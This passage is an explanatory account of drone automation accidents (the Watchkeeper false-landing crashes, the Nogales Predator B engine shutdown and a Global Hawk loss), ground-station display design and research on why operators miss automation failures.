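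The nine remaining causes of an automatic abort had no override of their own. The crew could bypass them only with the Master Override, which suppressed every automatic abort, so only the crew's own abort command could then stop the landing. It was intended for cases in which another circuit might put people at greater risk than landing. An aircraft running out of fuel over a town would be one such case.

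### How the software decided that it was on the ground

The Hermes 450, the drone Watchkeeper was developed from, had a mechanical switch on its main landing gear that closed when the wheels took the aircraft's weight. Thales told the inquiry that some of these switches had failed, and that rough landing strips made damage more likely. For Watchkeeper, Thales removed the switch and had the software infer ground contact from the aircraft's movements. Watchkeeper kept a mechanical switch on the nose gear, but only to stop the laser and radar from operating on the ground, and the landing software did not use it.

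When the main wheels touch, the runway pushes the aircraft up, and a moment later the nose drops. According to the Defence Safety Authority, the software registered a "ground touch" if, for a tenth of a second inside the time window,

a − r > 7

where r is the pitch rate in degrees per second, negative when the nose is dropping, and a is the departure from the vertical acceleration of steady flight, in metres per second squared. Subtracting a negative pitch rate adds to the total, so an upward jolt and a dropping nose both push it towards 7.

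A dropping nose alone could make the software register a touch. If an aircraft in flight pitches down at 12 degrees per second and a falls to −4, the total is 8, which is enough without any jolt. The formula therefore depended on the time window to exclude ordinary manoeuvres.

After a first touch, the software checked for a bounce, or "air jump". Once the acceleration had stayed above about 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the software treated the jump as over and set the aircraft's status to "on ground". An aircraft can easily produce that much acceleration, about a tenth of that due to gravity, by levelling out of a short dive.

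The computer also aborted the landing and reset the status to "in air" if the aircraft did not reach its landing roll within 2.8 seconds of the window opening. This was one of the nine aborts without an override of its own.

The Master Override removed that limit, and in one case it also made the window open earlier. If the override was on and the computer found after the underrun point that the laser altimeters were faulty or disagreed, the window opened at 20 metres instead of 1 metre. Without the lasers, the aircraft had to rely on satellite height, which might be wrong by several metres, and a window that opened too late could miss the landing.

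The extra exposure follows from the speed and the descent path. At 55 knots, or 28.3 metres per second, in still air:

from 20 to 7 metres: 13 / (28.3 × sin 3°) ≈ 8.8 seconds

from 7 to 1 metre: 6 / (28.3 × sin 1.5°) ≈ 8.1 seconds

The aircraft therefore flew for about 17 more seconds with the window open. The last metre takes about 1.3 seconds, so total exposure rose from 1.3 to more than 18 seconds. A 10-knot headwind would stretch the extra 17 seconds to about 21, because the aircraft would cover the same path more slowly. Wind also often brings gusts, which the aircraft would have to fly through.

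### WK031, October 2014

On 16 October 2014, a gust led to the crash of Watchkeeper WK031 as it returned to West Wales Airport from a training flight. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* identifies its operators as a civilian crew from UAV Tactical Systems, the joint company that builds Watchkeeper. FlightGlobal reports that the crew took precautions because of the weather, and that the system registered a landing while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet (3 to 4.6 metres) above the ground. The aircraft then pitched steeply nose down, hit the ground and was damaged beyond repair.

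Normally, the window would still have been closed at that height. According to the later inquiry by the Defence Safety Authority (2016), the laser altimeters had been giving false readings, probably from reflections off the wet runway, and with the Master Override on, the window opened at 20 metres. The gust then moved the aircraft in a way that satisfied the formula.

### WK006, November 2015

The second crash happened about a year later, on 2 November 2015, at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire. The Army crew took off shortly after 11 a.m. in fog, with surface visibility of 150 metres. The flight was a training exercise for the pilot and the payload operator, who had both finished their conversion course about three weeks earlier. The captain was an instructor with 92 hours of live flying on Watchkeeper. The forecast suggested the weather might improve in the afternoon, but the cloud base was still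 below 100 feet when the crew brought the aircraft back.

The crew prepared for cloud by selecting the Altitude Deviation override, as their cards instructed. Cloud could reflect the laser beams and make the aircraft appear to be almost touching the ground, and the override stopped these false readings from triggering an abort. The crew did not know that the same readings could open the landing window. The Defence Safety Authority reconstructed all three approaches from the aircraft's recorded data and found that the connect point was more than 300 feet up each time.

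| | First approach, 15:38 | Second approach, 15:42 | Third approach, 15:49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser readings at the connect point | 0.53 and 0.85 metres | 0.25 and 0.78 metres | 0.34 and 0.94 metres |
| Landing logic | Window opens; no touch registered | Touch, then "air jump" | Touch, "air jump", then "on ground" |
| Caution on the crew's screens | Land Status Timeout | Land Status Timeout | Land Status Timeout |
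| Result | Automatic abort | Automatic abort | Master Override suppresses the abort |

A small mode error followed the first abort. The crew sent the "land" command again, hoping that the aircraft would rejoin its approach. But the command had a different effect after an abort than it had on the approach, and the aircraft turned the other way and headed for the start of the landing route. Six seconds later the crew aborted by hand, and it turned back.

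After the second abort, the crew talked in the ground control station with the authorising officer, the experienced operator who had cleared the flight. They selected the Master Override less than three minutes after the abort. The choice had some logic, because the aircraft had aborted twice with the same caution and no specific override could suppress that abort.

The table below counts back from the impact.

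| Seconds before impact | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 62.0 | 362 feet (110 metres) | The aircraft passes the connect point in cloud, and false laser readings open the window. |
| 60.8 | – | The aircraft pitches down to join the descent path, and the software registers a touch. |
| 59.2 | – | The time limit expires. The Master Override suppresses the abort. |
| 58.5 | 325 feet (99 metres) | The status changes to "on ground" and stays there. |
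| 22.5 | 136 feet (41 metres) | The computer finds that the laser altimeters are wrong and stops using them. |
| 1.7 | 23 feet (7 metres) | The aircraft reaches the point where it should begin to level off. |
| 1.5 | – | The tail surfaces move to push the nose down. |
| 0 | Runway | The aircraft hits the ground 35 degrees nose down. |

It struck the runway just over 100 metres short of the planned touchdown point and slid for about 120 metres. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was beyond economical repair.

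The design's weakness is especially clear in the event at 22.5 seconds. The computer rejected both laser altimeters as unreliable but did not recheck the "on ground" status that their readings had made possible 36 seconds earlier.

### What the crew could have noticed

A manual abort would still have saved the aircraft. The Master Override never disabled that command, and any abort reset the status to "in air". The crew had about 57 seconds to intervene between the status settling at "on ground" and the tail surfaces moving, compared with 11 seconds at White Waltham. They had only a second and a half left once the tail moved.

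To use it, they would have had to recognise the danger from two brief messages. "Air Jump" appeared on the second and third approaches, and the Defence Safety Authority concluded that it meant the software had registered a touch. "Land Status Timeout" appeared on all three. On the first two approaches, it accompanied an abort that took the aircraft safely away. On the third, the crew had deliberately switched off the abort, so they would have expected to see the message again.

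The formal comparison would have revealed this. In the recorded data, the landing phase returned to "Approach" after the false bounce, and it had the same name whether the aircraft's status was "in air" or "on ground". But when the aircraft descended to 7 metres, it would level off and land if its status was "in air", and dive if it was "on ground". An analyst who modelled the landing rules as a state machine, and allowed the laser altimeters to give false readings at any height, could have found a path to the dive without knowing anything about fog.

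That last assumption is the difficult one, because a model in which the altimeters are always right would have shown the design to be safe. The manufacturer gave the altimeters an effective range of 1 to 50 metres, and the connect point was at about 110 metres, so no reading there could reliably measure height above the ground. The software used the readings anyway, without comparing them with the barometric or satellite height. The inquiry panel thought it reasonable to switch the altimeters on at that point to test them, but unreasonable to let them open the window.

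### Software, crew, training or organisation

*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) uses a field survey of airline pilots to compare two broad explanations of why crews are surprised like this. The first, a model of individual cognition, treats the workings of the automation as something that a competent pilot could and should know, and a surprise as a failure to monitor or understand it. In the second, a model of sensemaking, pilots carry a working explanation of what is going on, notice when events stop fitting it, and build a new one with the help of colleagues and displays. Much of the knowledge they need is spread among people and machines, so even an attentive pilot may not have it.

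The pilots' answers fitted the sensemaking model well. If the model is right, telling crews to pay closer attention will help less than giving them clearer signs and practice in revising an explanation that has stopped working. But the survey relied on what pilots remembered and chose to report, and people may remember a surprise as more puzzling than it was. The pilots also flew airliners from the cockpit, so unlike drone crews, they could feel a sudden pitch down.

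WK006 fits the sensemaking account better than the other. The crew believed, correctly, that cloud was causing unnecessary aborts, and they acted on that explanation. But it left out the connection between cloud and the landing window, and nothing they saw afterwards contradicted it strongly enough to make them look for a better one.

The Defence Safety Authority divided the blame in a similar way. It named three causal factors, which led directly to the accident: the use of laser height at the connect point to open the window, the cloud there, and flawed software logic. It listed the selection of the Master Override among 11 contributory factors, which made the accident more likely. This division can understate the override's role. Without the override, the time limit would have ended the third approach as it had ended the second, and the aircraft would have climbed away again.

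The panel called the crew's decision premature. At take-off the aircraft had fuel for about 14 hours, and it had been flying for less than five. The crew could have held, asked the manufacturer for advice, or waited for the fog to lift. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of waiting for a gap in the weather, and nobody phoned the Met Office. The captain felt pressed to land within the crew's duty hours, although these ran until about 7 p.m. and he knew plenty of time remained. Darkness was a more reasonable worry, since sunset was at 4:43 p.m. and the crew weren't used to recovering the aircraft at night.

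Waiting might not have solved the problem. Conditions at Boscombe Down improved slightly at 16:50, an hour after the crash, but the cloud base rose only to 200 feet. The connect point was at about 360 feet, so the aircraft would probably still have met cloud there. The crew would eventually have faced the same choice with less fuel. They would have gained most from waiting if they had used the time to contact somebody who understood the landing logic.

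Hardly anyone in the Army did. The flying supervisor was not qualified on Watchkeeper and learned of the difficulty only when the aircraft crashed. The Army considered that qualification desirable for 11 supervisory and safety posts, but nobody in those posts had it. The authorising officer was qualified, with 435 hours of live flying on the type, but had no specific training for his role. He also never put on a headset, so he could not fully discuss the crew's problem with them.

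Better training would have helped, but it could pass on only what somebody had written down. The technical manual described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft, and the Army's official operating limits did not cover cloud or visibility during landing. The panel had to read the software specification under the companies' supervision. It learned enough to explain this crash, but the Authority's Director General wrote that it never understood the logic well enough to say whether other conditions could cause another one. An ordinary crew could not have learned more from their manuals. Crews could have been taught to abort if "Air Jump" appeared at the start of an approach with the Master Override on, but before the crash nobody had worked out that they needed this rule.

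The strongest evidence against the organisations is that investigators had already issued formal safety advice about the landing software in February 2015, four months after WK031 crashed. According to the Defence Safety Authority, the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft treated the advice as a question of capability instead of safety. It reasoned that such a crash would probably happen on the runway, where it was unlikely to hurt anyone, and that the same weather was unlikely to recur. Thales suggested several remedies, including changing the altimeters, adding a physical sensor to the wheels, and removing or modifying the ground-touch logic when the Master Override was on. Thales then waited for the team, which was waiting for the full WK031 inquiry, although the Army had resumed flying in March.

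According to its official page, the *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) was published on 12 August 2016, nine months after WK006 crashed.

The team was right that the risk to people was low, and nobody was hurt in either accident. It was wrong about the weather because it had framed the question too narrowly. The WK031 accident required a gust and a window that opened at 20 metres, while the WK006 accident required fog, a routine change of pitch and a window that opened at 110 metres. In both cases, the underlying fault was that the software could classify a flying aircraft as on the ground and keep that status whatever happened next. Guarding against gusts would therefore not have prevented the WK006 accident.

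Since 2013 Thales had restricted its own flying at West Wales Airport when there was cloud at the connect point, but this further warning never reached the Army. The reason for the restriction was unrelated to the landing logic, but applying it at Boscombe Down could have kept WK006 on the ground that day. The Director General called this a missed opportunity.

The software is the most useful of the four explanations to act on, because correcting it protects crews who are tired or badly trained as well as those who choose the Master Override for good reasons. The panel recommended changing the logic so that the aircraft could not carry out its post-landing actions in the air, and asked for a review to find every other way it might register a false touch. It also recommended weather limits based on tests, a proper aircrew manual and specific training for authorising officers. These measures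 matter for surprises that nobody has yet found in the software, but they would have been a weak defence against this one because each depended on someone first understanding the logic.

### Later losses, and what accidents cannot count

The Army lost two more Watchkeepers near the same Welsh airport in early 2017, WK042 on 3 February (Defence Safety Authority, *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay*, 2019) and WK043 on 24 March (Defence Safety Authority, *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay*, 2019). Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* says that investigators blamed WK043's loss on a computer failure, with inadequate training contributing. WK043 came down about 20 minutes after take-off on a training flight, so it does not look like a third case of the landing fault. A computer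 problem combined with a crew unprepared for it is a familiar pattern, but it is too general to show a common cause.

Whether four losses in two and a half years is a high number depends on how many flights the fleet made. Two crashes from false landings would mean a rate of 1 per cent if there had been 200 landings, and 0.1 per cent if there had been 2,000. A crew at Boscombe Down needed to know, more specifically, how often an aircraft crashed when it landed through cloud with the Master Override on. Working that out requires a record of every such landing, including the uneventful ones. The Defence Safety Authority found that the battery's flight authorisation sheets for the previous 90 days were not a complete and accurate record of its flying.

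Accident records also omit the surprises that end well. On WK006's second approach, the software registered a false landing more than 300 feet up, and the time limit saved the aircraft. If the third approach had succeeded, there would have been no inquiry, and probably nobody would have found the false landing in the data. Other Watchkeepers may have registered false landings in cloud before then, aborted, and landed safely on the next attempt. Their crews would have seen only a timeout caution.

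## What a ground station shows the operator and what it leaves out

The Watchkeeper crew at Boscombe Down saw a timeout caution on their screens, but not the false landing that had caused it. Every ground station leaves something out, because information about a distant drone reaches the operator through sensors, a radio link and a display, and some of it can be lost at each stage.

### From the sensor to the operator

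Suppose the flood drone from the earlier sections loses some of its power and begins to sink at 5 feet per second. It measures its height many times a second but sends only one reading every two seconds to save bandwidth. The satellite link delays each reading by a second, so the height on the screen is between one and three seconds old and 5 to 15 feet too high. An error of that size hardly matters in the middle of a search, but it would matter during a landing. The operator may also never see something that starts and ends between two readings, such as a sharp jolt.

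The error grows if new readings stop arriving and the display keeps showing the last one. An altitude reading frozen at 1,200 feet looks the same as level flight, but after a minute the drone is 300 feet lower than the display shows.

An alarm helps only once the fault has grown large enough to trigger it. Williams (2012), in *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, an experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), used a simulated control station whose height alarm sounded when the aircraft was more than 450 feet from its commanded height. For an alarm of this kind,

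time to alarm = D / r + age of the data

where D is the alarm limit and r is how fast the value drifts. The flood drone would sink for 90 seconds before reaching the limit. If it sank at only 1 foot per second, it would take seven and a half minutes. A small, growing difference between the commanded and actual height would have been on the screen almost from the start, so the alarm would use up much of the intervention window. A tighter limit would sound the alarm sooner, but gusts would also trigger it more often.

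The operator also has to look at the right part of the screen. One of Williams's participants zoomed in to follow the route more exactly and missed an approaching aircraft beyond the map's edge. Another missed an aircraft that was on the map, apparently because they were concentrating on something else.

People who fly small drones within sight must divide their attention between the screen and the sky. To reduce this problem, *SafeSpect* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) tested a headset that overlays flight data on the pilot's view. In a simulated building inspection, 15 experienced drone users found safety information more easily with the headset than with a tablet. A version that switched between a task view and a safety view also reduced their mental load without harming the inspection.

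A pilot on board can notice trouble without looking at the instruments, by hearing the engine note change or feeling the aircraft shake. Pilots who fly drones beyond visual range usually have no live sound from the aircraft, according to *Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2019), a study of audio and video feedback. A 2005 review by Tvaryanas and colleagues, cited by Williams, found problems with instruments and sensory feedback in 26.5 per cent of the Predator accidents it covered.

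### What nine pilots remembered

In *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine pilots about where these gaps had caused them difficulty. The pilots flew medium or large fixed-wing drones beyond visual range, five in the Royal Air Force and four for companies. They averaged 527 hours on such drones, and most had also flown crewed aircraft.

Each pilot described two incidents, neither of which ended in a crash. In one, the pilot chose to intervene in automated flight. Three pilots intervened to avoid bad weather, three to deal with faults that the system had not yet reported, two to correct an input error, and one to keep the drone away from other air traffic. In the other incident, the system intervened or alerted the crew to intervene. Four of these nine incidents involved failed air data sensors, which take measurements such as airspeed.

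The interviews followed a model called the perceptual cycle, in which people's knowledge guides where they look and what they do, and what they find changes that knowledge. The interviewer used prompts about the pilots' knowledge, their actions and the world around them, with extra questions about trust.

One researcher sorted the pilots' remarks into categories, and a second independently sorted about 10 per cent of them. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

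κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of remarks on which the two agreed and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Their result was 0.51, which researchers conventionally call moderate. If chance alone would have produced 10 per cent agreement, for example, they put about 56 per cent of the remarks in the same category. Small differences between the category counts therefore mean little.

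Four categories stood out and together made up about a third of all the coded remarks.

| Factor | Remarks | Problems the pilots described |
|---|---|---|
| Display indications | 215 | The screen is often the only source of information, and a fault may produce no warning until a value crosses its limit. |
| The drone's status | 197 | Pilots discover a fault when the drone does something unexpected, such as descending when it should stay level. |
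| Technological conditions | 131 | Old or incorrect data can look normal, and some important information is in an awkward place. |
| System monitoring | 107 | Pilots have to keep watching and remember earlier values, which is tiring. |

When pilots explained why they had distrusted a drone, they most often said they hadn't known enough about how its automation worked. Almost as often, they said they hadn't known its current status or mode. One pilot recalled wondering, "What's lying to me? What's not lying to me?"

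Grindley and colleagues made 11 recommendations. They recommend that displays show a developing problem before it reaches an alarm limit, preferably in a form that makes change visible, such as a graph, because people find it hard to spot trends in numbers and text. One pilot already had such graphs. The researchers also recommend that ground stations detect and report old or incorrect data, and that displays include the safe limits so operators don't have to remember them.

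One recommendation is to consider conveying information through sound or touch as well as on the screen. Pilots who had worked close to a drone said that hearing it had helped them work out what was wrong. The remaining recommendations cover training, fatigue, the position of critical information, and research into why some people trust automation more than others.

These interviews show that the problems occur in real operations, even with experienced crews. Nine people are enough to reveal most common problems. If one pilot in four would mention a problem, there is about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.75⁹) that at least one of the nine will. But if only one pilot in 50 would mention it, there is an 83 per cent chance that none of them will.

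The interviews cannot show how often each problem occurs or how likely it is to cause a crash. The pilots could describe only faults they had eventually noticed, and they may have remembered some details wrongly. The factor they mentioned most often is not necessarily the most dangerous, because a drone pilot can hardly describe an incident without mentioning the display. More than half of the interviews were with Reaper crews, so they may reveal little about smaller drones. Most importantly, nobody flew with a redesigned display and compared it with the old one. The recommendations are well-founded ideas for experiments, but the interviews do not show that they work.

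### Does sound help?

Williams had tested one of these ideas 13 years earlier. The experiment had 32 participants, half of them qualified pilots and half with no flying experience. Each spent about 40 minutes supervising a simulated light aircraft as it flew a route.

Half the participants flew by clicking buttons to change heading and height, while the other half watched the aircraft follow the route automatically. Half of each group had only visual warnings, in which a number turned red. The rest also heard engine noise and a beeping alarm that was the same for every fault. Each of the eight combinations of experience, automation and sound had four people.

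Four of the 16 people without sound failed to respond to an engine failure within five seconds, whereas all 16 with sound responded in time. The effect size, phi, is 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Williams reported a significant difference (p = 0.033) using a chi-squared test, which is unreliable with such small counts. Fisher's exact test suits them better and gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the evidence in favour of sound is weaker than the reported result suggests. The same people heard both the alarm and the engine noise, so it is unclear which of them helped.

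Sound did not improve responses when the heading control failed, and it may have delayed some. The warning appeared only when the aircraft had drifted 10 degrees off its heading. Three of the eight pilots without sound pressed the recovery button before then, but none of the eight pilots with sound did, nor did anyone without flying experience. Some participants clearly noticed the drift early but held the cursor over the button until the warning came. They may have treated the warning as permission to act, although with only three early responses, the difference between the pilot groups could also be chance.

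Participants with more automation did not respond more slowly to failures, although Williams had expected them to. On the first leg, automation kept the aircraft closer to its route. The effect was large (partial eta squared of about 0.55, meaning that automation accounted for just over half of the variation in route error left after removing the other factors). On the second leg, pilots steering with the buttons stayed closer to the route than the automatic system did, because the system used a crude rule for when to turn.

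Flying experience made no difference to how people handled the engine failures. Another simulator study, *Effect of pilot and air traffic control experiences*, also found no significant differences in performance, workload or situation awareness between pilots, air traffic controllers and people who were neither.

### Putting the camera picture on a map

In *Comparing Situation Awareness for Two Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Human Interface Approaches*, Drury, Richer and colleagues (2006) tested a display meant to show operators where a drone's camera is pointing. The test took place at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The display placed the live video inside a larger picture of the terrain, which the computer drew from stored data. A transparent silhouette of the drone showed which way it was flying and how it was tilting. They compared this display with the same video in a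 plain window.

Twelve people used both the terrain display and plain video, half starting with each. They watched a simulated search lasting about 13 minutes and marked on a paper map where the lost hunters were. Their marks were off by an average of 54 millimetres with the terrain display and 66 millimetres with plain video. The map was about 250 millimetres wide, so the terrain display reduced the average error by about 5 per cent of the map's width.

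The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05). The effect size was moderate, at about 0.65, calculated by dividing the average improvement by how much it varied between people. But four of the 12 participants did worse with the terrain display.

The result also depends on how the researchers scored hunters whom participants did not mark, which was to count each one as an error of 125 millimetres, half the width of the map. This was reasonable, since ignoring missed hunters would have rewarded people for leaving out difficult ones. But one participant marked no hunters with plain video, so that person's score for plain video was entirely assumed. Without that participant, the average improvement falls to about 10 millimetres and is no longer statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09).

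Participants strongly preferred the terrain display, but they rated their knowledge of the drone's position relative to the hunters at only 3.9 out of 7 with it, compared with 2.7 with plain video. They did not steer the drone or respond to faults, so the experiment shows only that surrounding terrain can help people interpret video. In a real flood, the stored terrain might show roads and fields that are now under water.

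### One lever with two functions

A ground station can also mislead an operator about what its controls do. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone patrolling for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona. According to *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, the ground station had two nearly identical consoles. Normally the pilot flew from one while a second person controlled the camera from the other. A lever on each console did different things depending on which console was being used to fly the aircraft.

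| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console controlling the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the engine's fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The pilot's console froze, so he transferred control to the camera console. The checklist required him to match the two consoles' levers first, but he later said he was in a hurry and skipped this step. The camera console's lever was in its usual middle position, so the transfer shut off the engine's fuel.

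The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but not why. Engine readings normally appeared on the main screen of the pilot's console but not on the camera console's main screen. A lower screen did show the engine fault, but among several other highlighted warnings that were not ranked by urgency. The station used the same tone for every fault. The pilot also could not easily tell whether the camera console had frozen too, though it had not. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

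Instead, he and a technician switched off the ground transmitter to start the aircraft's lost-link procedure. According to the NTSB text in *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121*, the aircraft was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course, but it could not climb without engine power. It had switched off its satellite link to save battery power. It descended behind the mountains, out of range of the direct radio link, and crashed within 100 yards of a house without injuring anyone.

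The NTSB blamed the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor, who should have been in the room. The pilot had flown a Predator B for only 27 hours, compared with 519 on the earlier Predator A, whose console had no such lever to match. The consoles were also known to lock up, and had done so nine times in the previous three months, including twice on the day of the accident.

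Following the checklist would have prevented the crash, but the design allowed one forgotten step to stop the engine. A US Coast Guard crew had made the same mistake in 2004 with a very similar aircraft, although they restarted the engine. After the Nogales crash, engineers proposed blocking the transfer whenever the lever positions did not match. The NTSB could not assess that change because Customs and Border Protection and the manufacturer had not yet released the details. The NTSB also asked for clear visual and audible warnings of engine failures and console lock-ups, in order of urgency.

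### A locked workstation and a flight that continued

The US Air Force lost a Global Hawk surveillance drone near Grand Forks, North Dakota, on 6 August 2021 after a workstation froze. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* (2022) puts the freeze at about 6:16 a.m. The aircraft hit the ground at 7:27, according to CHIRP's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation (Abridged)*, so the crews had about 71 minutes to intervene.

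When the workstation froze, the aircraft headed home on a pre-programmed route. It did not begin its planned descent because the pilot had failed to cut the control link from the frozen workstation. It reached the start of its final approach too high and abandoned the landing. The pilot then cut the link, and the separate crew that handled take-offs and landings took control.

This second crew could have sent the aircraft a new route. Instead, the pilot sent an "altitude override" command, which left the aircraft about 4,000 feet too high when it reached the approach again. Neither he nor his instructor realised it was too high. Following its programmed logic, the aircraft began the landing anyway, overshot the runway and crashed in a field 6.8 miles to the north. The crash destroyed the $64 million aircraft but injured nobody.

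The Air Force investigators named the pilot's choice of commands and the instructor's failure to correct him as causes. They said the mission pilot's delay and the workstation lock-up contributed significantly. They connected the lock-up with the lack of a documented procedure for sending many detailed status requests in a short time. CHIRP emphasised that the pilots did not understand the aircraft's logic and fell further and further behind it.

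The crew needed to know how the aircraft's new height would affect the landing. A "command accepted" message would not have saved this aircraft, because the command did change its height.

### Rules that designers can test

These findings suggest several rules for ground stations. Experiments directly support only the two about sound and terrain, and both experiments were small.

| Rule | Reason for it | Evidence so far | Possible test |
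|---|---|---|---|
| Show the current mode, the next one and what will trigger the change | Pilots didn't know a drone's mode; the Global Hawk began a landing from too high | Interviews and an accident | Pause a simulation and ask what the aircraft will do next |
| Show change as well as state, with safe limits marked | Pilots had to remember earlier values | Interviews | Make a value drift and compare how quickly people notice on a graph and in numbers |
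| Mark old data | Stale readings looked normal; the console at Nogales froze | Interviews and an accident | Freeze one reading and time how long people take to notice |
| Confirm that a command took effect | The Nogales transfer stopped the engine without a clear warning | Accidents | Make some commands fail or cause side effects, and count how many people notice |
| Add sound to urgent warnings | More people missed engine failures without it | One experiment with 32 people | Test the alarm and engine noise separately |
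| Rank faults and give urgent ones distinct sounds | One tone covered every fault at Nogales | An accident | Trigger two faults together and time the correct diagnosis |
| Surround the video with terrain | People located hunters more accurately | One experiment with 12 people | Repeat it with people controlling the drone, and with outdated terrain |
| Block a handover when the controls disagree | Two crews stopped an engine by accident | An accident and an earlier incident | Count engine shutdowns during hurried handovers |

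To meet the first rule, the label has to distinguish every state in which the aircraft would behave differently, and Watchkeeper's display did not. The FAA's *An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft* recommends avoiding the problem by using controls without modes, so that the same input always has the same effect. That may suit basic steering, but it is harder to achieve in an aircraft that must also land itself or fly home when it loses its link.

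How soon a display should mark a reading as old depends on how quickly the value can change:

maximum age = largest acceptable error / fastest likely change

If an operator can tolerate a height error of 20 feet and the drone may sink at 10 feet per second, the display should mark a height reading as old after two seconds. A slowly changing battery reading might remain useful for a minute. A single time limit would either flag good battery data or leave a dangerous height error unmarked.

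The display can confirm that the station has sent a command, that the aircraft has received it, and that the aircraft is now doing what the operator wanted. Confirming the last of these requires a separate measurement, such as engine speed after a transfer of control. For a command that affects a later part of the flight, the display should also compare the plan with the predicted result, such as the height at the start of the approach. Williams's simulator displayed "recovering" after each button press, but the experiment did not compare the simulator with a version without that message.

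Adding all this information could make a station harder to use. In *Effect of Interface Design on Cognitive Workload in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Zhang (2017) gave each of 48 people one of three versions of a drone interface. The version with improved usability produced the lowest workload and worked best when the task became more demanding. The versions differed in several ways, so the result supports careful design in general more than any single rule above.

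A future experiment would need about 49 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in missed failures from 25 to 5 per cent. That is three times as many as Williams had in each of the groups with and without sound.

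## Why people miss failures in automation they are asked to monitor

Even if a ground station displays every sign of a fault, somebody must look at it, recognise the fault and know what to do. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes people worse at all three. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from airliners, but her argument fits drones closely.

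Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in "Ironies of Automation" that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Those tasks usually include watching the automation and taking over when it fails. An operator who controls a process by hand every day can change it with a few smooth adjustments, but one who is out of practice tends to overshoot, and then can't tell whether the original fault or their own commands are making the readings swing. Takeovers also tend to happen in unusual situations, so they require more skill than ordinary work from someone who has had less practice.

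Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly has no such time. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned through manual control, which later operators would never acquire.

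Checking a computer's decisions is also hard because the computer works faster than a person and takes more into account, so an operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called such checking "an impossible task". If designers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator should overrule it when they disagree.

Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. Suppose the flood drone's engine slowly loses power. The autopilot raises the nose to hold the commanded height, so the height reading stays steady while the speed falls. By the time the height changes, the aircraft may be close to stalling. Bainbridge proposed that automation should detect when its own corrections are unusual and make its failures obvious.

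She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators intervene so rarely. Kathy Abbott of the FAA said at the National Academies workshop on drones that the US Navy had a similar experience with its littoral combat ships. The Navy had tried to move towards autonomous ships and found that it needed more staff, and more senior staff, than planned.

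Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and ran no experiment of her own. Later researchers have tested parts of it separately, which is necessary because an operator can fail in several ways.

### Four explanations for one missed fault

Two hours into the flight, the flood drone's operator still hasn't reacted to the falling speed. There are at least four possible reasons, and experiments could test each one.

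| Explanation | What went wrong | What researchers measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining vigilance | Attention weakened during the watch | Faults detected and false reports made, minute by minute | People miss as many faults at the start as later on |
| Complacency | The operator checked the speed less often than its reliability warranted | How often people look at or open the relevant information | People check as often as is worthwhile and still miss faults |
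| Automation bias | The operator saw the speed falling but believed a message that the engine was normal | How often people follow wrong advice when other evidence contradicts it | People without the advice make the same mistake just as often |
| Out-of-the-loop problem | The operator noticed but had lost track of the flight and was slow to recover | Awareness, and the time and quality of recovery | People who were flying by hand recover no better |

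Research on vigilance began with wartime radar. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, had people watch a clock-like pointer that moved in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge cited his work when she wrote that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than half an hour when very little happens. This slightly overstates the limit, since Mackworth's watchers still caught most of the double jumps.

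A fall in detections doesn't prove that people have become less able to see the signal, because they may only have become more reluctant to report it. Researchers separate the two with

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of real signals that a person reports, F is the share of non-signals that the person wrongly reports, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more reluctance. Suppose an operator starts by reporting 84 per cent of faults and 2.3 per cent of harmless fluctuations, and later reports 50 and 0.13 per cent. Detections have fallen sharply, but d′ is about 3 both times. Only c has changed, from 0.5 to 1.5, so the operator can still recognise faults but demands much stronger evidence before reporting one.

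Complacency is harder to prove, because it requires a standard for how often people ought to check. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki pointed out in 2000 that even an ideal monitor with several things to watch will miss some failures. As a rough rule, if a later look would come too late, looking now is worthwhile when

λ · T · C > k

where λ is how often faults occur per second, T is how many seconds the operator has to catch one, C is the cost of missing it, and k is the cost of a look, including what the operator neglects meanwhile. If the flood drone has such a fault once in 1,000 flying hours and the operator has 60 seconds to catch it, a look has a 1 in 60,000 chance of finding it. Missing the fault would have to cost 60,000 times as much as the look. An operator who rarely checks a very reliable system may therefore be acting sensibly, and the loss of an aircraft afterwards doesn't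 show otherwise.

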